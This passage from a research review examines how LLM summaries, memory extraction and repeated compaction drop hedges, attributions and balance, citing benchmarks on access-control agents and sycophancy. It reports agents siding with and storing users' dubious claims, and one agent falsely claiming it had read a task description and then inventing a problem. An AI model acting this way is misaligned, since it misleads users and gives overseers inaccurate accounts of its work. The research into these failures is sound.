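A summary can favour one side by including more of what that side said, without changing any of it. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarize debates in the European Parliament. The summaries represented left-of-centre parties more accurately, mainly because they left out more of what other parties' speakers had said. Misrepresentation varied much less between parties. The models also tended to omit speeches from the middle of a debate. By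 contrast, Huang and colleagues found that it made no significant difference whether a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article came first.

The problem extends beyond politics. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models and found that almost all over-represented some social groups.

### How one summary can fit most of these findings

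Suppose a model condenses the Eastmere article to this:

> Eastmere may have lost 4,000 new homes since the council capped rents two years ago. Permits for new housing fell by 30 percent in the first year, and young families are struggling to find flats.

The tone is calm. "Chokehold" and the demand for repeal are gone. But the summary also drops the article's one concession, that tenants with a lease pay less than they otherwise would. Its wording is less slanted than the article's, and its selection of facts is more slanted. (It also omits Build Eastmere, a loss that matters more once the agent stores the summary as a note.)

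The methods described above would probably give different verdicts on it. These are guesses based on how the methods work:

| Method | What it responds to | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology judge | Partisan wording | Centrist |
| Framing jury | Any clear interpretation | Framed, since every fact suggests that the cap did harm |
| Comparison with partisan summaries | Similarity to each party's arguments | Closer to the Republican version |
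| Sentiment classifier | Change in tone | Negative to neutral, or no change |
| Faithfulness check | Support in the article | Every sentence passes |

All five findings could be right. Those of Kennedy and colleagues, Pastorino and Moosavi, and Vijay and colleagues are compatible because a summary can sound centrist and still present a policy mainly through its costs, and it can be closer to one party's version than to the other's while differing a good deal from both. The conflict over whether summaries contain too much centrism or too little is harder to resolve without running the same classifier on the articles and the summaries.

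A model can also be neutral in most cases and lean consistently in one direction in the rest. Wilde and colleagues tested four models from 2026 on 3,135 political prompts, which were questions about the news rather than requests for summaries. An automated judge, which the researchers had checked against their experts, rated 70 to 83 percent of the answers neutral. Among the failures with a clear direction, left-leaning answers outnumbered right-leaning ones by 15.5 to 1 for GPT-5.5, 12.7 to 1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.9 to 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok 4.3, right-leaning answers outnumbered left-leaning ones by 4.2 to 1.

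Selection may be a bigger problem for agents than in these experiments, where the models wrote general summaries, because an agent's web tool often summarizes a page to answer a particular question. If the question is whether a rent cap reduces housebuilding, a good answer need not mention that tenants pay less. An agent that later judges the policy as a whole would then miss a benefit that the original article acknowledged.

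### Why faithfulness scores miss these changes

Standard scores are a poor measure of framing because a summary can be both faithful and one-sided, as the Eastmere example shows. Some may even reward slant. ROUGE, one of the oldest, counts the words and phrases that two texts share. If a researcher scores a summary against its source, copying "chokehold" from the article counts as a match, while replacing it with "cap on rents" may not.

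BERTScore compares words by meaning, so a paraphrase can still score well. But it averages the results across words, so a single loaded word or missing attribution has little effect on the score. According to Cunningham and colleagues, standard metrics can give a high score to a summary that turns a speaker's opposition into support, provided the rest of the content matches. They can also give a high score to a summary that leaves out a speaker, if someone else in the debate held a similar position.

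Factual consistency scores, such as AlignScore, would be more likely to catch a reversed position, because they measure whether the source supports the summary. But they don't penalize omissions, so a summary that lists only a policy's drawbacks and one that lists only its benefits could both get a perfect score.

Results from Huang and colleagues show little relationship between a model's AlignScore and how evenly its summaries represent political sides. Llama 3 70B had the best AlignScore in its family, but also the widest gap between the most and least represented sides. Across all 13 models, the correlation between AlignScore and that gap is about −0.15.

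Accuracy and neutrality also diverged in the answers that Wilde and colleagues tested. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, with no false claims in 91.1 percent of its answers, but only 74.8 percent were neutral. Claude Opus 4.7 was neutral more often, at 82.2 percent, but only 58.9 percent of its answers were free of false claims. A developer who chose a summarizer for accuracy alone could easily end up with one of the more slanted models.

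## How stored notes turn reported claims into facts

A summary affects an agent only while it stays in the context window. If the agent saves a sentence from it, that sentence can influence answers weeks later, when the summary and the original article are no longer in the context window. Many agents use software that saves such sentences automatically. The evidence that agents turn reported claims into facts is strongest for these stored notes, though most of it comes from tests about access rights, budgets and personal advice, not politics.

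### Fact-extracting and verbatim memory

Mem0 is a memory product that developers add to their agents. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) describe its original design in *Mem0*. After each exchange between a user and an assistant, a language model receives the new messages, the ten before them and a running summary of the conversation, and returns a few short facts worth keeping. For each fact, the software finds the ten most similar stored memories. The model then adds the fact, updates an existing memory, deletes a memory that the fact contradicts, or does nothing. When the agent later needs information, the software searches for relevant memories and puts them in the prompt without the conversation they came from.

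According to Mem0's *Platform* migration guide, the current version extracts facts in a single pass and adds them without overwriting or deleting old ones. If a user moves house, both addresses stay in the store, and the search is supposed to rank the current one higher. The new version also stores the agent's own statements, which the old one often ignored, and gives them the same weight as the user's. So if an agent tells a user that rent caps reduce supply, that conclusion can become a memory.

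The alternative is to cut the text into chunks and store them unchanged. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) used chunks of 512 characters. The whole Eastmere article is about 460 characters long, so one chunk would hold all of it, including "may", the name Build Eastmere and "chokehold". Verbatim storage prevents laundering but also rules out shielding.

An compared storing chunks with storing extracted facts in the same system, changing nothing else. On a set of ten long conversations, the system answered 43.9 percent of questions correctly from chunks and 28.0 percent from extracted facts. On a second set, with about 115,000 tokens of history per question, the figures were 67.4 and 45.4 percent. Storing single sentences verbatim recovered about 10 of the 16 points lost in one batch, so rewording caused most of the loss. Extraction did no harm in a simple recall test where each fact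 was already one clean statement.

In one of An's examples, a user asks a programming assistant to "use type hints everywhere", and a summary records only that the user prefers type hints. The loss is small, and the sentence still reads well without "everywhere", just as the Eastmere claim does without "may". But An's questions had factual answers, so the results show that extraction loses detail in general but don't show that it loses doubt specifically. The system using verbatim chunks was worse at declining questions it couldn't answer, and each query cost 65 percent more.

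*HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark that tests each memory operation separately, also found persistent errors in how memory systems extract and update information. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out that combining facts the source supports can introduce a relation it doesn't support. For example, the Eastmere article reports a rent cap and a 30 percent fall in permits. A memory recording that the cap caused the fall adds a causal claim that the university study gives good reason to doubt.

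### From a passing remark to a standing fact

Kwon's *Manufactured Confidence*, from June 2026, examines what happens to doubt when models store claims as notes. The default extraction prompt in one of its tests asks for "short standalone statements (one per line) that a later agent can rely on". That instruction gives a model a reason to drop hedges, because a hedged statement sounds unreliable.

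Most of Kwon's tests involve an agent that controls access to computer systems. Each user has one of four clearance levels: viewer, editor, admin or owner. In the case with no attacker, someone mentions in passing that a colleague, Alice, has become an admin, and the conversation moves on. Alice later becomes a viewer again. A later message mentions this change in four sessions, while in four others it happens elsewhere and the agent never hears about it.

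Kwon ran the sessions through Mem0 and LangMem, a similar product from LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then decided four access requests per session. When the session included the correction, both products recorded it and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. Without the correction, the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with Mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. Mem0 had stored the remark as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026".

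These rates overstate the effect of extraction itself. A perfect record of the conversation would also have lacked the correction, and the test had no verbatim store for comparison. Some of the remarks may also have expressed little doubt in the first place, since "Alice made admin last Friday" is casual but not hedged. The test does show that neither product marked the memory as a claim made once and never checked.

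Kwon measured the loss of doubt more directly in a smaller test, giving claims about 12 people to Zep, a memory service that stores facts as a network of linked entities. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a fact, but it dropped the attribution from all 12 attributed claims and turned 11 of 12 rumours into plain statements. It also kept the original messages, so an agent could in principle check the stored statements against them.

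### Confident phrasing and named sources

Extraction can remove both a claim's source and its hedge. To find out which loss matters more, Kwon bypassed the memory store and put notes into the agent's prompt that all made the same false claim, that Alice was an admin, in different wording. The table shows the percentage of decisions in which each model granted access it should have refused, with 72 decisions per cell.

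| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Flat statement, attributed to a user | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| "Probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded but never verified | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The repeated 81 is the maximum possible with this mix of requests, reached when a model granted every request permitted for an admin but not for a viewer. Naming a user as the source of the claim made a clear difference only for Haiku, and attributing it to an official "system of record" made no clear difference for any model. Hedging the claim made a large difference for all five models.

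Kwon also reversed the test for three of the models. Alice was now an admin, but the note described her as only a viewer. With a flat statement in the note, all three refused every legitimate request, so the models were not simply inclined to say yes. With a hedged one, Sonnet and Llama stopped refusing, but GPT-4o-mini still refused every request.

These figures give a rough estimate of the retained share. If a store turns "Alice is probably an admin" into "Alice is an admin", GPT-4o-mini's wrong grants rise from 40 to 81 percent, a retained share of about 2. Sonnet's rise from 0 to 81 percent. Its retained share is undefined because the hedged remark had no effect, but the increase is larger, so extraction does the most harm to the model most sensitive to hedges.

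By the same logic, losing the source would do these models little harm, since most of them ignored it. But the source in this test was "a user", who had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. A source such as "a landlords' campaign group" is much more informative, and Kwon's result can't show whether a model would use that information.

Hedges on numbers may also work less well than hedges on yes-or-no claims. In a second task, an agent approved expenses using a note that overstated the remaining budget. When the note stated the figure without a hedge, every model wrongly approved 38 percent of requests, again the highest rate possible. Writing "probably around" before the figure lowered that to 33 percent for Sonnet and left it unchanged for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen. Only Haiku's rate fell sharply, to 5 percent. A statement that nobody had ever reconciled the figure brought all five models to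 5 percent or less. The Eastmere estimate of 4,000 homes is also a number, so "may have cost" might protect an agent less than the table about Alice suggests.

### "Reportedly" and other news phrases

Journalists often mark a claim as second-hand with a single word. Kwon tested several such markers on three models, with 20 decisions per cell. These are the percentages of wrong grants:

| Marker | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
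|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| "Sources say" | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| "Reportedly" | 85 | 85 | 60 |
| "Apparently" | 50 | 85 | 85 |
| "Supposedly" | 60 | 35 | 40 |
| "Allegedly" | 35 | 35 | 75 |
| "Probably" | 0 | 35 | 35 |

"Sources say" affected none of the models, and "reportedly" affected only Llama. In a larger test, four of five models treated "reportedly" exactly like a flat statement. GPT-5.4 was the exception. Its rate of wrong grants across three hearsay phrases, including "reportedly", was 5 percent, compared with 41 percent for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

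The models' written reasons suggest that they disregarded the word in different ways. In 19 grants based on "reportedly", neither GPT-4o-mini nor Llama mentioned the uncertainty. Sonnet mentioned it 18 times but still granted access, so it apparently treated a report as sufficient. That is a poor rule for access control, but it may be reasonable when reading a newspaper, where "reportedly" can mean that a competent journalist trusts a source without having confirmed the claim.

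The choice of marker could still change how an agent reads a political claim. Suppose a summarizer rewrites "the cap may have cost the city 4,000 new homes" as "the cap reportedly cost the city 4,000 new homes". If these results hold for political claims, the second version would persuade most of the models far more, even though a reader might consider the two about equally cautious.

Adding a warning to a confidently worded memory is not a reliable fix. When Kwon gave five models correct memories labelled as unverified, they declined to decide in 0 to 74 percent of cases, depending on the model. When told not to trust the memory, they declined every time, which is safe but makes the memory useless. A second source worked much better, and three models that could check the memory against a reliable staff directory made the right decision in every case. Political questions have no such directory,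 and the nearest equivalent in Eastmere is the university study.

Changing the extraction step also helped. Kwon told the extracting model to keep hedges and attributions, and wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45 to 10 percent. Agents still acted on memories from confident, authoritative statements, so the instruction did not simply make everything sound doubtful. (Labelled fields for doubt and source, which Kwon proposes in *Explicit, Not Longer*, take the same idea further.)

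### Checking memories against their sources

If extraction loses doubt in predictable ways, software might catch the loss before the memory enters the store. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) describes a free tool that tries to do this with word lists instead of a language model. It compares each sentence of a new memory with the source sentence that shares the most content words with it. Five checks look for a missing hedge, attribution, negation, condition or date. Two more look for totals that no longer add up and conclusions that have lost the figures behind them. If the tool can't find a matching source sentence, it reports that it couldn't check the memory.

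The smooth Eastmere note should fail this test because it omits the source sentence's "may" and "according to". But a writer could also attribute the claim by writing "Build Eastmere puts the loss at 4,000 homes", and a word list might not include "puts the loss at".

Kwon argues that this limit is built into the method. English has few explicit ways to say "not", so a list of them can be nearly complete, and the tool found 94 percent of negations in expert-annotated texts. The ways to express doubt or credit a source are open-ended. The tool found 66 percent of hedges and, in sentences from 1,008 political news articles, 49 percent of attributions. If the tool doesn't recognize an attribution, it can't detect when that attribution is lost.

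Longer lists still missed most of the unusual hedges and attributions they weren't written to catch. Kwon wrote a set of such phrases, then added 40 terms to catch them. The share caught rose from 25 to 92 percent on that set, but was only 14 percent on a new set of similar phrases. Three more rounds of additions, drawn from outside texts, raised that to 29 percent. A small language model that examined one sentence at a time had recall 15 to 17 points higher than the lists on the two open-ended categories.

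Two Claude models were worse than the word-list tool at detecting misleading memories. Kwon asked them to compare 44 real memories with their sources, and a person had judged 20 of those memories misleading. The tool flagged 95 percent of the 20, while Claude Sonnet 5 flagged half and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 30 percent. The models often explained that the memory captured the core fact, which was true but didn't address whether it had dropped the source's doubt. The comparison probably favours the tool, since Kwon seems to have tuned it on the same collection of memories. Still, it suggests that a model can overlook lost doubt for the same reason that a faithfulness score does.

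*FACTWASH* also found that how common this kind of loss is depends heavily on the material. Of 20 memories judged misleading from conversations containing hearsay, 11 (55 percent) had lost a hedge, an attribution, a negation or a limit on the claim's scope. Of 29 such memories from business emails, only 2 (7 percent) had. Because these percentages cover only misleading memories, they do not show how often extraction distorts hearsay overall. Kwon wrote the conversations to contain hearsay, and one person labelled the emails, agreeing with their own earlier labels 70 percent of the time.

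In the other 27 bad memories from emails, the extracting model had invented claims or inferred them wrongly. In one, the model wrote that Lynn worked with Steve in logistics, when the sender had only asked the two of them whether logistics could produce a report. For ordinary factual text, invention may be a bigger problem than laundering. Political news is full of disputed claims and attributions, so it probably resembles the hearsay conversations more, but nobody has measured how often laundering happens there.

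Kwon tested an unmodified version of Mem0 on ten remarks containing hearsay. Mem0 stored eight memories, and the tool flagged five of them. In one, "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" had become "Alice was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026". The memory no longer indicated that the claim was a rumour, and it included a date that the source never gave, which can make the claim look better researched than it was.

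Kwon's tool had more trouble with news summaries. In one public collection, it flagged 37.5 percent of the sentences that all three human annotators had judged free of errors. Kwon explains this partly by noting that a summary can reasonably leave out "according to the AP", while a memory can't. The distinction is less clear for agents, because an agent may summarize a page and later extract a memory from that summary.

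### When an agent saves what a user believes

*Manufactured Confidence* used a few dozen constructed situations. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, the Personal Agent Sycophancy Benchmark (PASB), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*. Sycophancy here means siding with a user's claim instead of judging it independently. Sixteen models attempted the benchmark's 1,600 tasks in two personal-agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw.

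Each task begins with a five-turn chat in which the user makes a dubious claim. In one chat, the user says that it is never right to throw things away and that people should catalogue everything, a method the user calls Sentimental Archiving. The software then deletes the chat and keeps only the notes the agent chose to write. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients without mentioning the method. One agent had saved the claim as a preference, and its guide told the clients to catalogue every item.

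A judge model scored the answers in the second chat on whether they sided with the claim, relied on it, presented it as fact, or extended it. The failure rate is the average of these four scores. Some failures occur even without a note, because a model may reach the same view on its own, so the relevant comparison is between runs with and without a saved claim.

| Group of runs | Claim not saved | Claim saved | Difference |
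|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.6% | 68.1% | 32.5 |
| Preferences, same subject | 37.9% | 76.3% | 38.4 |
| Personal dilemmas, same situation | 39.9% | 71.4% | 31.5 |
| Questions on a different subject | 17.8% | 43.4% | 25.6 |
| Earlier generations of four model families | 47.3% | 75.9% | 28.6 |
| Latest generation of those families | 16.8% | 40.8% | 24.0 |

In both programs, every model failed more often when a claim had been saved. The saved claim also affected answers on subjects the user had never connected with it, though less often.

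The agents decided what to save, so saving doesn't explain all of the difference. An agent that finds a claim convincing is more likely both to write it down and to repeat it later. Comparing runs of the same task reduces the gap only slightly, to 28.4 points. The judge is a more serious concern. It couldn't see which model it was scoring, but it could see the saved notes, and it was instructed to start by finding the claim there. This may have made it more likely to see the claim's influence in the answer.

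The notes often gave the claim more authority than the user had given it. Mao and colleagues call this status promotion, in which a passing opinion becomes a stable preference, a background fact or a procedure for future tasks. Chen and colleagues warn about this kind of growing authority in their survey of agents that learn from experience. Mao and colleagues found status promotion in 38.8 percent of all runs. In 25.0 percent, the note dropped the claim's source, its uncertainty or the fact that it was only the user's view. Since agents saved the claim in only about 40 percent of runs, promotion seems to be the normal result of saving. However, the researchers annotated promotion themselves and used an automatic check to count saved claims, and the two counts don't always agree. For the model MiniMax-M3, the annotations show promotion in 34.1 percent of runs, while the automatic check found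 a saved claim in only 22.8 percent.

How the user phrased a claim strongly affected whether the agent saved it. Hermes-Agent saved 74 percent of claims presented as a note the user had written, but 23 percent of the same claims presented as an opinion. OpenClaw saved only 7 percent of claims presented as an opinion. Repeating a claim over several turns hardly changed how often agents saved it, but failures in the second chat became somewhat more common.

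Newer models fail much less often overall. In Hermes-Agent, GPT-5.5 failed in 70.8 percent of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 15.2 percent. In OpenClaw, the rate fell from 53.5 to 12.7 percent. The latest models challenge the user more often and save less. But their failure rate is 2.4 times as high when they have saved a claim as when they haven't, compared with 1.6 times for their predecessors. The difference in percentage points has shrunk only a little, from 28.6 to 24.0.

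Mao and colleagues tested four remedies on MiniMax-M3. The table shows the failure rate on questions about the same subject after two turns of correction.

| Correction | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| User takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| User asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| User tells the agent to treat all notes as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

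Retracting the claim helped least, presumably because the note often stayed unchanged. Treating every note as unverified worked best, but these results don't show how many useful notes the agent then ignored. In Kwon's access tests, distrusting every memory made agents reject correct ones too.

The fourth remedy was to tell the agent firmly, before the first chat, not to save such claims. This cut saving by about two-fifths and lowered the overall failure rate from 35.3 to 29.3 percent in Hermes-Agent and from 36.5 to 29.9 percent in OpenClaw, slightly below the rate for runs with no saved claim. Having fewer notes can explain only part of the drop, about two of the six points in Hermes-Agent by a rough calculation from the published rates. The remaining notes also showed less status promotion, which may account for some of the rest.

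### What carries over to political sources

The extraction step is the part most likely to work the same way on political text. A memory system uses the same prompt whether the text concerns Alice's clearance or Eastmere's rents, and short, definite statements are preferable for the same reason in both cases. Kwon found that each of four extracting models removed hedges from at least four of five test sentences, so the problem isn't specific to one model. Political news also relies on attributions and on words like "reportedly", which were preserved least well in these tests.

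Agents may not act as readily on a political note. The note is a model's only information about a fictional Alice, but its training data includes a great deal about rent control, and its answers often take a position on the subject. That could make an agent sceptical of a note that disagrees with that position, or too accepting of one that agrees. An agent answering a political question can also search for more evidence, which most of the access agents couldn't do.

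The claims in PASB came from the user, whom an assistant has been trained to please. An assistant has no similar reason to please a newspaper, so it may be less inclined to accept an article's claims. On the other hand, it may be more inclined to challenge a user's odd opinion about clutter than a plausible figure from a news site. PASB doesn't show which effect is stronger. The closest test with political content in memory is Hagar's, where one-line notes changed which publishers an agent cited, but those notes described the user and made no claims about policy.

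None of these experiments used slanted wording, so they can show laundering but not shielding. To compare the two effects, a researcher would have to give the same agent the partisan article, the extracted note, and the note with its source restored, each separately, and compare the agent's conclusions.

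## Repeated summarizing and notes that agents write for themselves

A memory system may rewrite a claim only once, when storing it, but an agent on a long task can rewrite the same claim many times, because each compaction summarizes the previous summary. The agent also adds its own guesses and conclusions, which pass into the next summary together with what it has read.

### How compaction works

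The software that runs the agent repeats a short cycle:

1. It counts the tokens in the context window and starts a compaction when the count passes a limit.
2. It adds a message telling the model to summarize the history.
3. The model writes the summary.
4. The software drops most of the history and builds a new context from the system prompt, the summary and anything it keeps word for word.
5. The agent carries on until the count passes the limit again. The next summary then covers the earlier summary and everything since.

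Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, both do this automatically, according to Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*

*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the prompt that Codex uses to have a model write a concise handoff summary for another model that will take over the task. The summary should cover progress and decisions so far, important context, constraints and user preferences, the remaining steps, and any data, examples or references needed to continue. The next model also receives a short preface stating that another model began the work, with instructions to build on the summary and avoid duplicating effort.

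The prompt has no instruction to record who made a claim or how sure they were. A model could count Build Eastmere among the references needed to continue, but it could just as easily keep the figure of 4,000 homes and leave out the landlords. The preface may also discourage checking the article, since rereading it would duplicate work.

The Codex-style method that Yang and colleagues tested keeps the user's earlier instructions in the context word for word. If the user asked how rent control destroys housing, that wording remains after every compaction, but the articles the agent read do not.

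The summaries can be extremely short. In one set of coding tests, compaction reduced an average of 71,530 tokens to 397, a ratio of about 180 to 1. The Eastmere article is roughly 100 tokens long, so a proportional share of that summary would be about half a token, and a claim from the article would survive only if the model gave it more space than that.

The agents scored higher on those tests with summaries (28.7 out of 100) than with the full history (24.4). A developer who looked only at scores like these would see no reason to keep attributions, which programming tasks rarely need.

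A simpler way to save space is to delete old tool results. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents whose context keeps growing, describes this kind of context editing as pruning by rule. No model rewrites the text, so each page either stays in the context word for word or is removed, and pruning can't turn "may have cost" into "cost". But it can remove a page and leave the agent's own remark about it, such as "so rent caps reduce supply", which separates the claim from its source just as effectively.

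An agent may also fail to notice what pruning has removed. Yang and colleagues describe a coding session in which a selection method dropped the task description and kept the agent's short preamble. The agent said it had read the description, invented a different problem and spent about twenty steps looking for files that did not exist. It could have recovered the description with its ordinary tools, but it had no sign that anything was missing.

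### How small losses add up

Suppose each compaction keeps the Eastmere claim with probability 0.98 and, when it keeps the claim, keeps the attribution with probability 0.9. After n compactions, the probability that the agent has the claim without its source is

0.98ⁿ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The chance that the claim survives without its attribution is 10 percent after one compaction, 37 percent after five and 53 percent after ten. It then levels off and falls to 36 percent after fifty, because by then the claim itself has often disappeared. The two probabilities behind these figures are invented, but they show that repeated summarizing can strip a claim of its attribution more often than not, even if the summarizer is fairly careful each time. Real losses are probably less regular, since a model may copy a sentence that is already short, including its attribution.

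Checking each summary for faithfulness may not catch these losses, if the check compares it only with the text it replaced. Here is how the claim might change over four rounds:

> 1. A landlords' group estimates that Eastmere's rent cap may have cost 4,000 homes.
> 2. Eastmere's rent cap may have cost an estimated 4,000 homes.
> 3. Eastmere's rent cap cost an estimated 4,000 homes.
> 4. Eastmere's rent cap cost 4,000 homes.

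The second version is faithful to the first. A lenient checker might also accept the third and fourth, because each makes only a small change. The fourth is plainly unfaithful to the article, but by then the article is no longer in the context.

### What chains of rewriting do to a text

Researchers study repeated rewriting with versions of the telephone game, in which each player passes on the previous player's message. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), an early study of language models, ran chains of 50 steps from 20 human-written texts. At each step, a model received the previous text and was asked to rephrase it without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The instruction stayed the same throughout each chain. The six models, which included GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are long out of date.

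The researchers tracked each text's toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. To see where the chains were heading, they fitted a straight line to the results:

final value = a + s × initial value

If s lies between −1 and 1, repeating the chain would move every text toward the same value, a/(1 − s). They call this value an attractor and define its strength as 1 − s. For example, with a = 0.3 and s = 0.4, the attractor is 0.5, and a text that starts at 1 reaches 0.7 after one chain and 0.58 after two. The slope s resembles the retained share, because two texts that start one unit apart are s units apart after one chain, but it describes the text, not a reader's judgment.

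Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero and had the strongest attractors. Texts moved most strongly towards an attractor when models were told to continue them, and least when models were told to rephrase them. Rephrasing changed the spread of positive and negative texts little. Of the three tasks, rephrasing is the closest to compaction, so these results suggest that repeated rewriting removes insults but leaves a text's favourable or unfavourable tone largely intact. The toxicity results are weak evidence of what happens to a word like "chokehold", which is harsh but not rude.

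The first step was also a poor guide to later ones. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at first but much more toxic after nine steps. A developer who tested only one summary could pick the wrong model for a long chain.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tracked facts instead of tone. They had small models translate texts of 100 to 200 words from English into another language and back, 100 times. One news article was about a lorry driver fined after his load of slabs fell and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. In the version after ten rounds through Thai, a bus was fined $50,000. After 50 rounds, the bus received $50,000 in compensation instead of a fine, and after 100 rounds, the compensation went to a small car.

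The researchers then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check how many of the individual claims in each version the original supported. On news articles, Llama 3.1 8B lost accuracy more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. In the most demanding chain, where each round passed through four other languages, the original supported only about 5 percent of the claims after ten rounds.

Accuracy also declined when models rephrased articles in English, and it was still falling after 100 rounds. But with the temperature near zero, Llama's accuracy in the French chain dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. Stricter instructions to preserve the original also reduced the drift.

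That sensitivity to instructions is a problem for the whole line of research. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of social simulations that use language models, re-ran a different telephone experiment, in which 15 agents were told to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the meaning decayed significantly faster. The decay did not differ significantly from that in a chain told to be as inaccurate as possible, though the difference was close to significance (p = 0.08). The audit also criticizes Perez and colleagues for using models that merely paraphrase and have no memory in which to process what they receive.

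The measured drift therefore depends heavily on what the experimenters asked for, and none of these experiments used a compaction prompt. The Codex prompt includes an instruction to be concise but none about accuracy, which might make drift worse. But an agent rarely compacts 100 times, and it keeps taking in new evidence that could correct an earlier mistake. Summarizing a partisan article for a few rounds with a real compaction prompt would be a more informative test than 100 rounds of translation.

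### Context collapse

Detail can also disappear all at once when an agent keeps a file of lessons from earlier tasks and a model rewrites the whole file to add new lessons. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) calls this "context collapse".

*Agentic Context Engineering (ACE)*, a page on the teaching site DAIR.AI that summarizes the ACE paper, gives an example from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. The agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent when its file of notes had grown to 18,282 tokens. The next rewrite cut the file to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, lower than with no file.

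This is one dramatic case, and the usual loss may be much smaller. In one of the paper's comparisons, an older method that cumulatively rewrites its notes lowered the average score by 1.5 percentage points compared with an agent with no notes. Adding and revising separate entries, without rewriting the whole file, raised it by 7.6 points.

*Agentic Context Engineering* also describes a brevity bias, a tendency to drop specialist detail in favour of concise summaries. A file on a political question, cut to 122 tokens, might have room for "rent caps reduce supply" but not for the permit figures, the landlords or any contrary evidence. The collapse in AppWorld came after about 60 updates, so a test of the first few compactions would not have revealed it.

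### A bias that summarizing reduced

In one experiment, summarizing removed most of a bias that agents would otherwise have passed on. Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, had an agent write four answers to each open-ended question. An evaluator that favoured long answers chose which ones to store, and an unbiased evaluator chose answers for a separate store. A second agent then answered questions using one store or the other. Liu measured the bias it picked up as the distance between the two sets of evaluation scores.

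The distance was 13.18 when the stores kept the answers without any loss and 2.03 when a model merged similar entries by summarizing them. This is a reduction of about 84 percent, or a retained share of 0.15, which is strong shielding.

The result gives only limited reason to expect that summarizing would also reduce political slant. Summaries are shorter than the texts they replace, so almost any summarizer would weaken a preference for length. The bias was also slight to begin with, since answers averaged 298 words in the biased store and 290 in the other. The effect appeared with an older DeepSeek model, but not with DeepSeek V4-Pro or, in a single exploratory run, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The length of the stored answers did not affect these newer models even without summarizing, so there was no bias for summarizing to reduce.

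Liu also tried an evaluator that favoured signs of authority, such as "studies show" or the names of institutions, which is closer to how a slanted article persuades. The bias did not spread to the second agent in any of 15 controlled runs (the distance was always 0.00). However, Liu notes that in the runs on open-ended questions, the candidate answers all scored about the same no matter how many such phrases they contained. The biased evaluator may have had little effect on what went into the store, so the zeros may not be evidence that memory filtered anything out.

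Summarizing made the authority phrases denser, from 3.2 to 5.1 per 100 words. Liu's explanation is that summarizing cuts words throughout the text, but a phrase like "according to research" is attached to a key claim and is kept with it. Density can rise even if some phrases are lost. If the summaries were half as long as the originals, for example, about a fifth of the phrases would have disappeared. The remaining phrases could help or harm a later reader, because "according to research" can be an honest attribution or a way to make a weak claim sound stronger.

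### Political attitudes from the work itself

So far, the slant has come from something the agent read or from an evaluator. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall, Imas and Nguyen tested whether an agent's working conditions could produce it instead. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They told each agent that it was "Worker C" on a team of four and had to summarize a technical document.

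Half the agents had their work accepted quickly, with clear feedback. For the other half, a manager rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong. The researchers also varied the pay, the manager's tone and whether poor performers faced being shut down and replaced. Afterwards the agents rated political statements from 1 to 7.

Agents that went through the repeated rejections expressed less faith in the system's legitimacy. The largest change was in agreement that society needs radical restructuring. Sonnet also became more favourable to redistribution and labour unions, but the other two models did not. Pay and the manager's tone made no large difference.

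The shifts were small, at about 2 to 5 percent of the scale. The largest Cohen's d was −0.6, for Sonnet, which researchers usually class as medium to large. Cohen's d divides a difference by the typical spread of the answers, so even a slight change can look large when a model gives nearly the same answer every time. For comparison, the conservative texts in the experiments by Geng and colleagues moved Grok 4's ratings by 37 points out of 100.

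In a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions, the researchers asked agents to write a note of two or three paragraphs for a future instance of themselves in a different setting. New agents then read these notes and did the easy version of the job. On average, agents given notes from the repeated-rejection condition still shifted in the same direction as their predecessors. The article shows this shift only in a chart and doesn't give its size as a number.

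The notes rarely mentioned politics and mostly described the working conditions. Gemini, for example, told its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice". If the effect is real, filtering out partisan claims or restoring attributions would have done little to prevent it, because the notes contained few political claims to remove or attribute.

One objection is that the agents were playing a role. Their training data contains many accounts of badly treated workers, so a model in that situation may continue the story with the opinions such a worker would hold. The researchers largely accept this but reply that a role can still affect how an agent screens job applicants or settles insurance claims. That is plausible, but they measured survey answers and short pieces of writing, not such decisions.

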